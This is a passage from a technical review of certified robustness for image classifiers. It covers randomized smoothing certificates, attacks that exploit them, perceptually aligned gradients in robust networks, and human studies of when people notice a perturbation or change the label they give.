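All of these perturbations are small. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 1% error allowance, even a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of at most 3.91σ, or 0.98 at this noise level, so a perturbation within 2R has an l2 norm below 1.96. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, that is an average change of at most 1.3 levels on the 0–255 scale, and within 1.5R it is less than one level. Many of the perturbations must have been smaller still, because in Cohen and colleagues' main results at this noise level, about a quarter of the correctly labelled pictures had a certified radius below 0.5. For those pictures, a perturbation within 2R changes the values by less than two thirds of a level on average.

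A perturbation outside the certified radius is therefore not necessarily visible. However, Cohen and colleagues did not show the altered pictures to people, and some of the changes may have been concentrated in a few pixels. Saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit file would also remove part of the perturbation through rounding.

### The measured gap depends on the attack and the proof

Other attacks have needed much larger perturbations. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) let the attacker see only the label that the smoothed model returns. They ran three such attacks on 200 ImageNet images, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The average perturbations were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Besides using different networks and noise levels, they gave the attacker less information than Cohen and colleagues, who could use the network's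 gradients. The large ratio mostly reflects how hard it is to attack with labels alone, and is weak evidence of how far away the nearest error is.

Maho and colleagues found that larger certificates did not always come with greater resistance to attack. Using more noisy copies gives larger certificates, but it made the attacks easier. All three attacks use a binary search to find where the label changes, and with few copies the vote near that point varies between queries, which causes errors in the search. A network trained on noisy pictures, with σ = 0.25, also had larger certificates than an ordinary network smoothed at σ = 0.15, but it was no more resistant to attack.

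The ratio also depends on how tight the certified bound is. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* finds an average ratio of 3.4 between the radii found by attack and the certified radii. It calls this comparable to image classification, and cites Cohen and colleagues for the claim that the true radius there is often at least twice the certified one. Cohen and colleagues' experiment doesn't support that claim. It showed that the factor is below two for more than half of the images, and it didn't establish whether the factor reaches two for the rest.

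Better statistics can narrow the gap between certified and true robust radii by raising the certified ones. Certifying an image against many possible classes normally requires a correction for the number of classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a smaller correction, usually equivalent to having only three to five classes. This makes the ImageNet certificates less conservative without running the network more times. The model and its true robust radii stay the same, so this part of the gap came from the statistics.

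### An attack that uses the certificates

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a model's certificates to attack it. Because a certificate rules out adversarial examples inside its radius, the attack starts with a step slightly longer than that radius, in the direction that most reduces the winning class's lead. It then computes a certificate at the new point and repeats the process, skipping every region that earlier certificates have ruled out.

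The second stage begins once the label has changed. The altered picture usually has its own certificate for the wrong label, so the attacker can move back towards the original by almost the full radius of that certificate and be sure that the label stays wrong. If the altered picture is 3.0 away from the original and its certificate has a radius of 0.8, one move shortens the perturbation to about 2.2. Further moves shorten it again.

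Cullen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network and the noise level. They replaced the vote with a smooth approximation so that the attack could use gradients. They tested 18-layer networks on three data sets, with two noise levels for each. PGD was the strongest of the existing attacks they compared. Each median below covers only the pictures on which that attack succeeded. The last column converts the new attack's median to 8-bit steps, assuming 224 by 224 pictures for ImageNet.

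| Data set and noise | Success rate, new attack / PGD | Median l2 norm, new attack / PGD | Median multiple of certified radius, new attack / PGD | Average change, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 1.82 / 1.96 | 18 steps |
| MNIST, σ = 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 1.90 / 2.23 | 20 steps |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 1.56 / 1.72 | 3.8 steps |
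| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 1.56 / 1.77 | 5.8 steps |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 2.27 / 3.11 | 0.7 steps |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 2.57 / 2.88 | 0.9 steps |

Cullen and colleagues report that their attack produces the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduces the median perturbation norm by more than 10%. The new attack is clearly ahead on the first measure, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The 74% figure is hard to reconstruct from their detailed results, in which the new attack found the smallest perturbation on between 63% and 97% of the pictures, depending on the data set and noise level, while no other attack exceeded 35%. The average lead over the runner-up is about 70 percentage points. For ImageNet at σ = 1.0, they report the new attack's share as 54% in the text but 63% in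 the table.

The 10% figure compares the new attack's median with that of the next best attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the two attacks succeeded about equally often, the reduction ranges from 7% to 15%. The reductions on ImageNet are far larger, at 44% and 58%, but the new attack succeeded on many fewer pictures there, and these may have been the easier ones. Because of computing demands, Cullen and colleagues also tuned PGD for ImageNet on only 50 pictures, compared with 500 for their own attack.

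The ImageNet results don't show that an attacker needs the certificates to get close to the certified radius. At σ = 0.5, Cullen and colleagues' new attack succeeded on 63% of the pictures, but only about half of those successes, or 31% of all pictures, were within 2.27 times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues' simpler attack had a 53% success rate within twice the radius. However, the two experiments used different networks and noise levels, and Cullen and colleagues were looking for wrong answers that would also receive a certificate, which is harder.

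The ratio of perturbation norm to certified radius can be misleading, because it also grows when the certified radius shrinks. In another test, Cullen and colleagues attacked a larger CIFAR-10 network trained with MACER, a method meant to increase certified radii. At σ = 0.25, the median successful perturbation had a norm of 0.83, the same as in the CIFAR-10 row at σ = 0.5. But this was 24 times the certified radius, because the certified radii were about ten times smaller.

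### Can the certificates stay secret?

Cullen and colleagues conclude that publishing certificates, which are meant to protect a model, can make it less secure by helping an attacker find small perturbations. Their attack saves the attacker time and leads to smaller perturbations. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the median attack took 4.5 seconds, compared with 51 for PGD. The attack does not break any certificate or change the true robust radius.

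Keeping the certificates secret offers no protection against an attacker who has the network, because the attacker can compute them. Attackers have this access in most work on robustness, including Cullen and colleagues' own experiments.

Keeping the certified radius secret also does little against an outsider who can see the vote shares. The smoothing theorem gives the radius from the shares and σ, so a 99% share at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16. An outsider who guessed σ = 0.75 would get 1.74, which is too large but still useful. Cullen and colleagues found that their attack could still produce shorter perturbations in some settings with σ overestimated by 50%.

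They therefore recommend releasing only the label. They did not test how much protection this gives, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker could build a substitute model and attack that instead. Maho and colleagues' results suggest that attacks are much harder when the attacker sees only labels, but the models being compared are so different that this is weak evidence.

Secrecy also makes certificates less useful. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a system accepts an answer if its certificate reaches a required radius and abstains otherwise. Every response then reveals whether the certified radius meets the requirement. An attacker could alter a picture step by step and watch for the first abstention. If the system hides this information too, its users cannot tell which answers are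 certified. Withholding certificates may slow an outsider down, but it is no defence under the threat model for which certificates are designed.

### How far certificates reach on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues set the starting point in 2019 with certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Their summary table mistakenly lists the 19% under the model with σ = 0.50, whose certificates cannot exceed a radius of 1.91. According to the full results in their appendix, it belongs to the model with σ = 1.00. Certifying pictures at radius 2.0 therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 percentage points more than the summary table suggests.

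In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the highest certified accuracy among methods whose certificates hold with certainty. They trained a separate model for each of two radii. The model for radius 36/255 labels 57.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2%, compared with 40.7% for the best earlier method in their comparison. The model for radius 1 labels 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier method.

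Smoothing still reaches higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks, with a statistical guarantee. At radius 0.14 (almost exactly 36/255), Zargarbashi and colleagues correctly certify 56.1% of ImageNet pictures using 2,000 noisy copies of each, which they compare with 35.0% for a Lipschitz network from 2023. Smoothing's lead is 21 points over that network but 15 over Hu and colleagues' newer one.

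At larger radii, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) gives 32.7% at 1.5 and 24.8% at 2.0, ahead of every method in its own comparison. However, its CIFAR-10 certified accuracy of 12.5% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5 needs an explanation, because the radius is again above the usual ceiling of 1.91. Standard smoothing would need about 218,000 noisy copies of a picture, all with the same label, to certify it at that radius.

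| l2 radius | Average change | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Results from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.1 steps | not reported | 56.1% (smoothing), 41.2% (Lipschitz) |
| 0.5 | 0.3 steps | 49% | |
| 1.0 | 0.7 steps | 37% | 22.4% (Lipschitz) |
| 1.5 | 1.0 steps | 29% | 32.7% (smoothing) |
| 2.0 | 1.3 steps | 19% | 24.8% (smoothing) |
| 3.0 | 2.0 steps | 12% | |

The table leaves out some of the strongest smoothing methods, which use a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) to clean each noisy copy before a classifier labels it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster and beats every ImageNet result it was compared with except those from the diffusion-based methods.

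Diffusion-based smoothing works less well at larger radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces this to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, which make the cleaned images differ from those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier to handle these errors gave a certified accuracy of 92.0% on MNIST at radius 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to label noisy images directly. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet exceeded that of diffusion-based methods by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about 1/85 of the computation. They found no sign that the gains from larger models and more training had levelled off.

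Computing time also limits the use of certificates. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that Cohen and colleagues' procedure would need more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the certification step to a single run of the network by weakening the guarantee. They limit how often the system approves a changed answer, averaged over future inputs, and the limit was 5% in their ImageNet test. Because this guarantee is an average, it doesn't give a firm lower bound on the true robust radius of any particular picture. Their method approves 56% of pictures, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

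### Whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly

Along any path away from a picture, the model's label changes at an exact point. That point differs from picture to picture, so accuracy over a test set can decline gradually. In Cohen and colleagues' results at σ = 1.00, certified accuracy is 44%, 38%, 33%, 26%, 19%, 15% and 12% as the radius rises from 0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.5. The sudden drop to zero at σ = 0.50 comes from the sampling limit, not the model.

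Lipschitz certificates have no sampling limit, and their certified accuracy also declines gradually as the radius grows. One of Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks labels 85.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and has certified accuracies of 73.2%, 58.8% and 43.3% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The rate of decline depends on the network and its training. An older network in the same comparison labels only 71.6% of unaltered pictures correctly but has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at the largest radius.

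Performance beyond the radius used in training is less clear. Hu and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks with radii up to 1.5 times the one they tested, so their results describe performance within the training range. In smoothing, the nearest equivalent to a training radius is the amount of noise in the training pictures. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls when this amount differs from the amount used in the vote, and that training with too little noise seems worse than training with too much.

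Attack results also suggest that robustness declines gradually beyond the certified radius, though they depend on the strength of the attack. Cohen and colleagues' success rate rose steeply from 17% at 1.5R to 53% at 2R, but their attack still failed on many pictures. Cullen and colleagues found that the distance needed beyond the certified radius grew roughly exponentially with the required success rate. A minority of pictures therefore needed much larger perturbations than the rest, although the trend partly reflects attack settings strong enough to erase a picture's content.

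Maho and colleagues found that an attacker had to change a single picture only slightly more to get the wrong answer in 80% of queries instead of half. None of these experiments follows one model's accuracy under attack from inside its training radius to well outside it, so they do not show whether accuracy starts to fall faster at that radius.

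## Generated images: what large perturbations of robust models look like

Cohen et al. and Cullen et al. looked for perturbations just large enough to change a smoothed model's answer. If a search continues far beyond that point, it fills the picture with what looks like noise when the network is ordinary, but when the network is robust, features of another class appear and the picture starts to turn into one of something else.

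A model has what researchers call perceptually aligned gradients if following the gradient of a class score makes an image look more like that class. The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. If an attacker who wants the label "goldfinch" follows the gradient of such a model's goldfinch score, the picture comes to look more like a goldfinch.

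### The search within distance 40

Santurkar and colleagues had shown this effect for adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarial examples generated during training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) asked in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* whether it also occurs under randomized smoothing. They smoothed a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network) with noise of σ = 0.5. The network had learned from ImageNet pictures with random noise added, and had never seen an adversarial example. From a starting photograph x₀ and a target class t, they searched for

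x* = the x with ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ 40 that has the highest average of logit_t(x + noise).

A logit is the network's raw score for a class, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The average runs over all possible Gaussian noise, so its gradient has to be estimated. Kaur and colleagues drew 20 noisy copies at each step and averaged their gradients:

estimated gradient = (1/20) × Σᵢ ∇logit_t(x + noiseᵢ).

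The images came from 300 steps of projected gradient descent, each of length 0.7. Using more than 20 copies made little difference, while a single copy gave slightly less developed images, such as a terrier with fewer ears. Maximising the logit gave more convincing images than maximising the smoothed model's probability for the class.

A norm of 40 corresponds to an average change of 26 steps per value. It is 21 times the largest radius that the usual procedure can certify at this noise level, and twice the norm of the change that replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in Tramèr and colleagues' example. An attacker could use it to change every value in an area of about 77 by 77 pixels by 0.3. A perturbation of this size is therefore large enough to add a new object, though the search may not produce one.

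With an ordinary network, the search produced a grainy version of the original image with no coherent features of the target class. With either the smoothed network or an adversarially trained one, the altered images resembled the target class. The search on the ordinary network used steps four times as long, and Kaur and colleagues do not explain why. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network did not change the images much, so adversarial training is not necessary for the effect.

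They also generated pictures without a starting photograph, using a random seed image with the same average colours and correlations as the target class. The results looked like the class but often lacked overall coherence. One "solar dish", for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes.

At a noise level of σ = 1.0, the search tended to produce a single instance of the target class, while at σ = 0.25 it tended to scatter features of the class across the image. A plausible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that noise hides fine detail more than large shapes, so a network trained with heavy noise would have to rely on the shape of the whole object.

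These findings rest on visual inspection. Kaur and colleagues neither asked people to label the images nor measured the resemblance. They chose the starting photographs and target classes at random for most of their examples, including the comparison of noise levels, so selection is only a partial concern. They do not say how they chose the examples that compare the three networks. The certificate does not help explain the images, because they lie far outside its radius.

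### Why the changes carry class features

Ordinary training places few constraints on gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the gradients of a standard classifier can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. For example, adding the ripple 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a score moves the score by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. Training on clean pictures barely penalizes such ripples, but adversarial training does penalize them because the attacks follow the gradient. The lack of constraints explains why an ordinary network's gradient can look like noise, but not why a robust network's gradient looks like a bird.

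Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that real pictures lie on a curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small move along the surface gives another plausible picture, while a move off it adds something like noise.

Their argument starts with the effect of a small amount of Gaussian noise on a class score f. On average, the squared change in the score is σ²‖∇f‖². If only the part of the noise that points off the manifold is kept, it is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Therefore

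(squared change from off-manifold noise) / (squared change from all noise) = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖².

A model is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. These two conditions are nearly the same, and the equivalence is exact only as the noise shrinks to zero, but it turns a question about appearance into one about robustness. For CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated a manifold of 128 dimensions in a space of 3,072. A gradient with no preferred direction would have about 96% of its squared length off such a manifold.

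The next step concerns the best possible classifier, which knows exactly how probable each picture is within each class. Write p(i|x) for the probability of class i given picture x, and p(x|i) for the probability density of the picture within that class. The classifier's gradient for class i is

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j).

Every term on the right lies along the manifold, so the gradient does too. If the background is unrelated to the class, it contributes the same amount to every ∇log p(x|j), and it cancels because the probabilities p(j|x) add up to 1. This leaves the part of the picture that distinguishes the classes, which Srinivas and colleagues call the signal. Following this gradient would change the bird but not the branch. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie along the signal.

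Real robust models are not perfect classifiers, and robust training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that it still reduces sensitivity more off the data manifold than along it. The penalty on ‖∇f‖² is the sum of penalties on the gradient's on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The network needs the on-manifold part to tell classes apart, so reducing it lowers accuracy. Training can remove the off-manifold part with little loss of accuracy because that part does not help classify real pictures.

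This predicts that stronger robust training will first reduce sensitivity off the manifold and only later along it, when accuracy should drop. Srinivas and colleagues found this order in CIFAR-10 networks under three kinds of robust training, including the noise training that smoothing uses. They also compared the networks' gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which a picture becomes more probable. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked, and then fell as the networks became too insensitive to classify well. In another test, they placed a letter "A" next to each MNIST digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the irrelevant letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

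These results support the account, but it has gaps. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. They scored similarity with a metric based on another neural network, not with human judgements. They also note that the split between signal and background may not exist when there are many varied classes, because the background then carries information about the class. This may well apply to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their theorem covers small changes around real pictures, but a search out to norm 40 goes far from the starting photograph.

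An energy-based account helps explain the results of long searches. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a class's logit as a negative energy, where low energy means that the picture and label are probable together. Raising the logit, as Kaur and colleagues did, then moves the search towards pictures that are more probable for that class under the model. On CIFAR-10, the average energy gap between a clean picture and its attacked copy was 10.18 for an ordinary network and 1.46 for an adversarially trained one. But the energies of generated pictures matched those of real pictures less well in adversarially trained networks than in networks trained to model the pictures themselves. This is consistent with the overlapping solar dishes, which have the features of the class but don't form a realistic whole.

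### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work finds the same association in other settings. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) found that a robust classifier's gradient changed much less than a non-robust classifier's when the noise in a picture changed slightly. This stability should allow successive steps to build up a feature instead of undoing one another. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows gradients from attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a model, and those of adversarially trained models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

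Pictures generated from robustly trained networks are not always recognisable, however. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They started from random noise and followed the gradient of a class until the network was 90% confident in that class, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting pictures vary in. Real pictures of a class vary in about 10 dimensions. The examples below are ordered by the share of test pictures that each network classifies correctly under attack at 8/255.

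| Accuracy under attack | Result of the search | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | noise for every class | about 3,060 of 3,072 |
| 43% | noise for every class | 1,397 to 3,016 |
| 60% | recognisable dog and horse | about 300 for these classes |
| 71% | recognisable horse, dog and deer | 80 to 140 for these classes |

The test is partly biased toward this outcome because the search stops at 90% confidence. An ordinary network reaches that level after a tiny change to the starting noise, so the result still looks like noise. For the classes with the fewest dimensions, the search has to cover an l2 distance of about 24. Kaur and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every network the same large budget and number of steps.

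Salvatore and colleagues' results also show a limit of the off-manifold account. If a network were insensitive to off-manifold changes at every distance from real pictures, its gradient would never remove the starting noise, and the final pictures would vary in thousands of dimensions. For some classes, however, the most robust networks remove most of the noise. This is consistent with Srinivas and colleagues' theorem, which concerns small changes near real pictures, but something else must explain what happens far from them.

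The search method also affects whether the generated images are recognisable. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) generated recognisable volcanoes and street scenes from ordinary CLIP models, which match pictures with text and have no special robustness. They built each picture as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and adjusted all the layers together. Changing the pixels directly gave the usual noise-like patterns. A model therefore doesn't need to be robust to produce recognisable images, although their method also averages gradients over 32 shifted and noisy copies, which resembles smoothing.

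An attack can produce recognisable images even when the model is not robust. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence combines a network's predictions across several noisy resolutions. Attacking it from a blank image with "cat" as the target produces cat-like features. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) reports that the defence kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 11% under attacks designed for it.

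### When a new answer is an error

Kaur and colleagues call their images adversarial examples because the search targeted a label other than the original. But if an image now shows the target class, the target label is correct. The table separates three cases, assuming that the model's original answer was right and that any new answer is the target class.

| Altered picture | Model gives the new answer | Model keeps the old answer |
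|---|---|---|
| The change is visible, but the subject is still clear | sensitivity error | correct |
| The picture is ambiguous | no agreed error | no agreed error |
| The picture shows the target class instead | correct | invariance error |

The ordinary network's grainy pictures seem to belong in the top row. Pictures with scattered features of the target class may be ambiguous, particularly if the original object is still visible. ImageNet's scoring rule allows one correct label per picture and does not cover a photograph that is partly a dog and partly a bird. It would be reasonable for a model to abstain or give both labels low confidence.

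Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) drew a similar distinction in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They wanted a model to change its answer when, and only when, people would change theirs, and they set no requirement for pictures that people cannot label. On CIFAR-10, they judged changes of 8/255 to be invisible, while changes of 32/255 often altered the label. At 16/255 the results were mixed. One attacked picture of a frog looked partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training would still train the model to answer "frog". Training at 16/255 instead of 8/255 reduced one method's accuracy on clean pictures from 81% to 65%, which Addepalli and colleagues attribute to such conflicts between the training label and what people see.

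What a perturbation of a given norm looks like also depends on the type of attack. Addepalli and colleagues found that gradient attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to add features of another class, while attacks based on random search tend to leave the original subject clear. Counting every changed answer at a large norm as an error can make a robust model look worse than it is, because following the model's gradients leads to images for which the new answer is right.

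A robust model can still make errors on images closer to the original, because its answer can change early in a search, well before the picture shows anything new. Cohen and colleagues changed a smoothed model's answers with perturbations far too small to draw a new object in most pictures. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that perturbations typically needed about twice the norm to change people's answers about as often as a robust network's.

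A robust model's answer also cannot settle what a picture shows. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two labels, and the majority view of the other viewers predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time. The four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, since exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given choice, but none of the four did clearly better than the rest. For a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial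 training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of natural pictures and does not directly teach it where the boundaries between classes should lie beyond that distance.

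## Human studies: what people notice and when they change the label

Kaur and colleagues judged their generated pictures by eye, and so did Addepalli and colleagues when they called a change of 8/255 invisible. Experiments with participants give better evidence. In some, researchers ask whether participants notice that a picture has changed, which locates the visibility threshold, and in others they ask what the picture shows, which locates the label-change distance. Neither measurement can replace the other, because people can easily notice a change that doesn't alter the label, such as a red dot on a photograph of a goldfinch.

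### How large a change people notice

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested whether any pixel norm predicts what people notice. If one does, each picture must have a single threshold in that norm, the same for every kind of change, above which people see a difference. The researchers used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and prepared ten ways of altering them, from changing a single red value to applying two standard attacks on a network. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

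The table gives some of the median thresholds. Dark values rise and bright values fall by the same number of steps, except in the attack.

| Picture | What changes | Steps per changed value | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 31 | 2.1 |
| Panda | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 57.5 | 3.8 |
| Panda | central block of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 | 4.1 |
| Panda | whole picture | 9.5 | 19 |
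| Cat | central block of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 | 2.3 |
| Cat | 288 pixels around the eyes, red only | 37 | 2.5 |
| Cat | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 62 | 4.1 |
| Macaw | whole picture, PGD attack | 2.0 on average | 4.1 |
| Macaw | whole picture | 8.5 | 17 |

The l2 threshold varies by a factor of nine for the panda alone. The l-infinity threshold is no more consistent, ranging from 6 to 57.5 steps.

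Another choice of p would not help, as the two sets of 288 red values on the cat show. If s values each change by a, the p-norm is a × s^(1/p). Both changes have the same s, so under any p-norm they should become visible at the same a. But people noticed the change around the eyes at 37 steps and the scattered one only at 62. Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the 3-norm came closest to a constant threshold, but the threshold still varied a good deal.

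The macaw result can be roughly compared with certificates, because an average change of two steps per value is about what the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results allows. For this kind of change, a perturbation just outside a typical ImageNet certificate would be too small to notice. The experiment also made changes easy to notice, because participants knew one was coming and could go back to the original. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that someone inspecting images in practice may never see the original.

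Newer studies mostly set limits in l-infinity. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested 30 pairs of original and altered face photographs at each limit. Participants were wrong 65% of the time at 4/255, no better than guessing, and 39% at 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people, using a picture altered by 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed image. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 therefore seems to lie near the visibility threshold for larger photographs.

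Detection rates mean little without the rate of false alarms. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed people 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures. Participants identified 42% of the altered ones at a limit of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Their accuracy on the unaltered pictures also fell at the smaller limit, which suggests that they were guessing more.

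In a second test, ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. The researchers told them that half were altered, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. They picked 84% of one attack's pictures, 54% of another's and about 30% of each of the other two. Because participants had to pick half the pictures, these rates had to average 50%, so they can't be used to locate a threshold. They do show that changes under the same l-infinity limit differ greatly in how visible they are.

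People may also accept a large change that looks natural. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred an altered picture to the original, with 0.5 meaning no preference. For an ordinary noise attack, the score fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when the average l-infinity norm rose to 0.347, or 88 steps. It fell from 0.476 to 0.437 for attacks that changed colour and from 0.433 to 0.406 for attacks that changed texture, and neither drop was significant. Measuring preference is a weaker test than measuring whether people notice a change, because a recoloured wall can look natural and still be obviously different from the original.

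### Distances closer to human vision

People seem to agree on which pictures look alike. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the five altered pictures closest to an original from a set of up to 20. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. A distance that matched people's shared judgement would be a better basis for a threat model.

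The best-known candidate is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It runs two pictures through a neural network, rescales the activity in each layer, and takes the l2 distance between the resulting lists of numbers. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested it on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Online participants saw two pictures for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and said whether the pictures were the same. They made about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs, and called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

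An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with an ordinary AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of image pairs that people called different. The l2 norm did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS was computed with an untrained network. Because the correlation uses averages for whole attacks, it does not show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice the change to a particular picture.

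Sen and colleagues had reached a less favourable result with a simpler network distance, based only on the last hidden layer of Inception V3. At the point where people could just notice a change to the macaw, this distance was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for the PGD attack. The PGD figure is probably higher because the attack was designed to disturb that same network, so it changed the network's internal values much more than it changed what people saw. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet and measured distances across many layers, which should reduce the problem.

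Structural similarity (SSIM), an older score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, can also be misleading. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows two pictures of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, where 1 means identical. One of those pictures and a copy of it with uniform noise added scored only 0.77, although the animal was the same. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. It does not call even the smaller changes imperceptible, because neither SSIM nor LPIPS is a test on people.

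Using better distances in training makes networks more robust. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network against attacks limited by LPIPS and tested it on a 100-class part of ImageNet. It classified 32.5% of pictures correctly under all five of the other attack types, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against l2 attacks. Their strongest LPIPS attack still cut the LPIPS-trained network's accuracy to 2.4%.

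Even a perfect measure of visibility would not show whether a change alters the label people give an image. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish a perceptual threat model, which allows only changes that people cannot see, from an unrestricted one, which allows any image that people and the classifier label differently. Only the unrestricted threat model allows a bright sticker that fools the classifier. Addepalli and colleagues tried to use LPIPS to separate changes that alter the label people give from changes that don't. LPIPS computed with an ordinary AlexNet could not separate them, so they used an adversarially trained network instead.

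### Equal norms, different labels

Sharif and colleagues ran the first large test of how people label pictures that have been altered within a norm limit. They recruited 399 people and gave each one 25 pictures to label, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered pictures. A second saw attacks meant to fool a network without misleading people, and a third saw changes meant to mislead both. Within each of the three experiments, the two altered sets had the same or nearly the same norm. (The l0 norm counts how many pixels change.)

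| Norm and data set | Unaltered | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0, 4% to 5% of pixels, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2 norm 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity norm 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the shares of answers that matched the original label. For CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues made both altered sets with gradient attacks, steering one towards high SSIM with the original images and the other towards low SSIM. On pictures this small, the l2 norm of 6 amounts to 28 steps per value, and the l-infinity norm of 0.1 allows up to 25.

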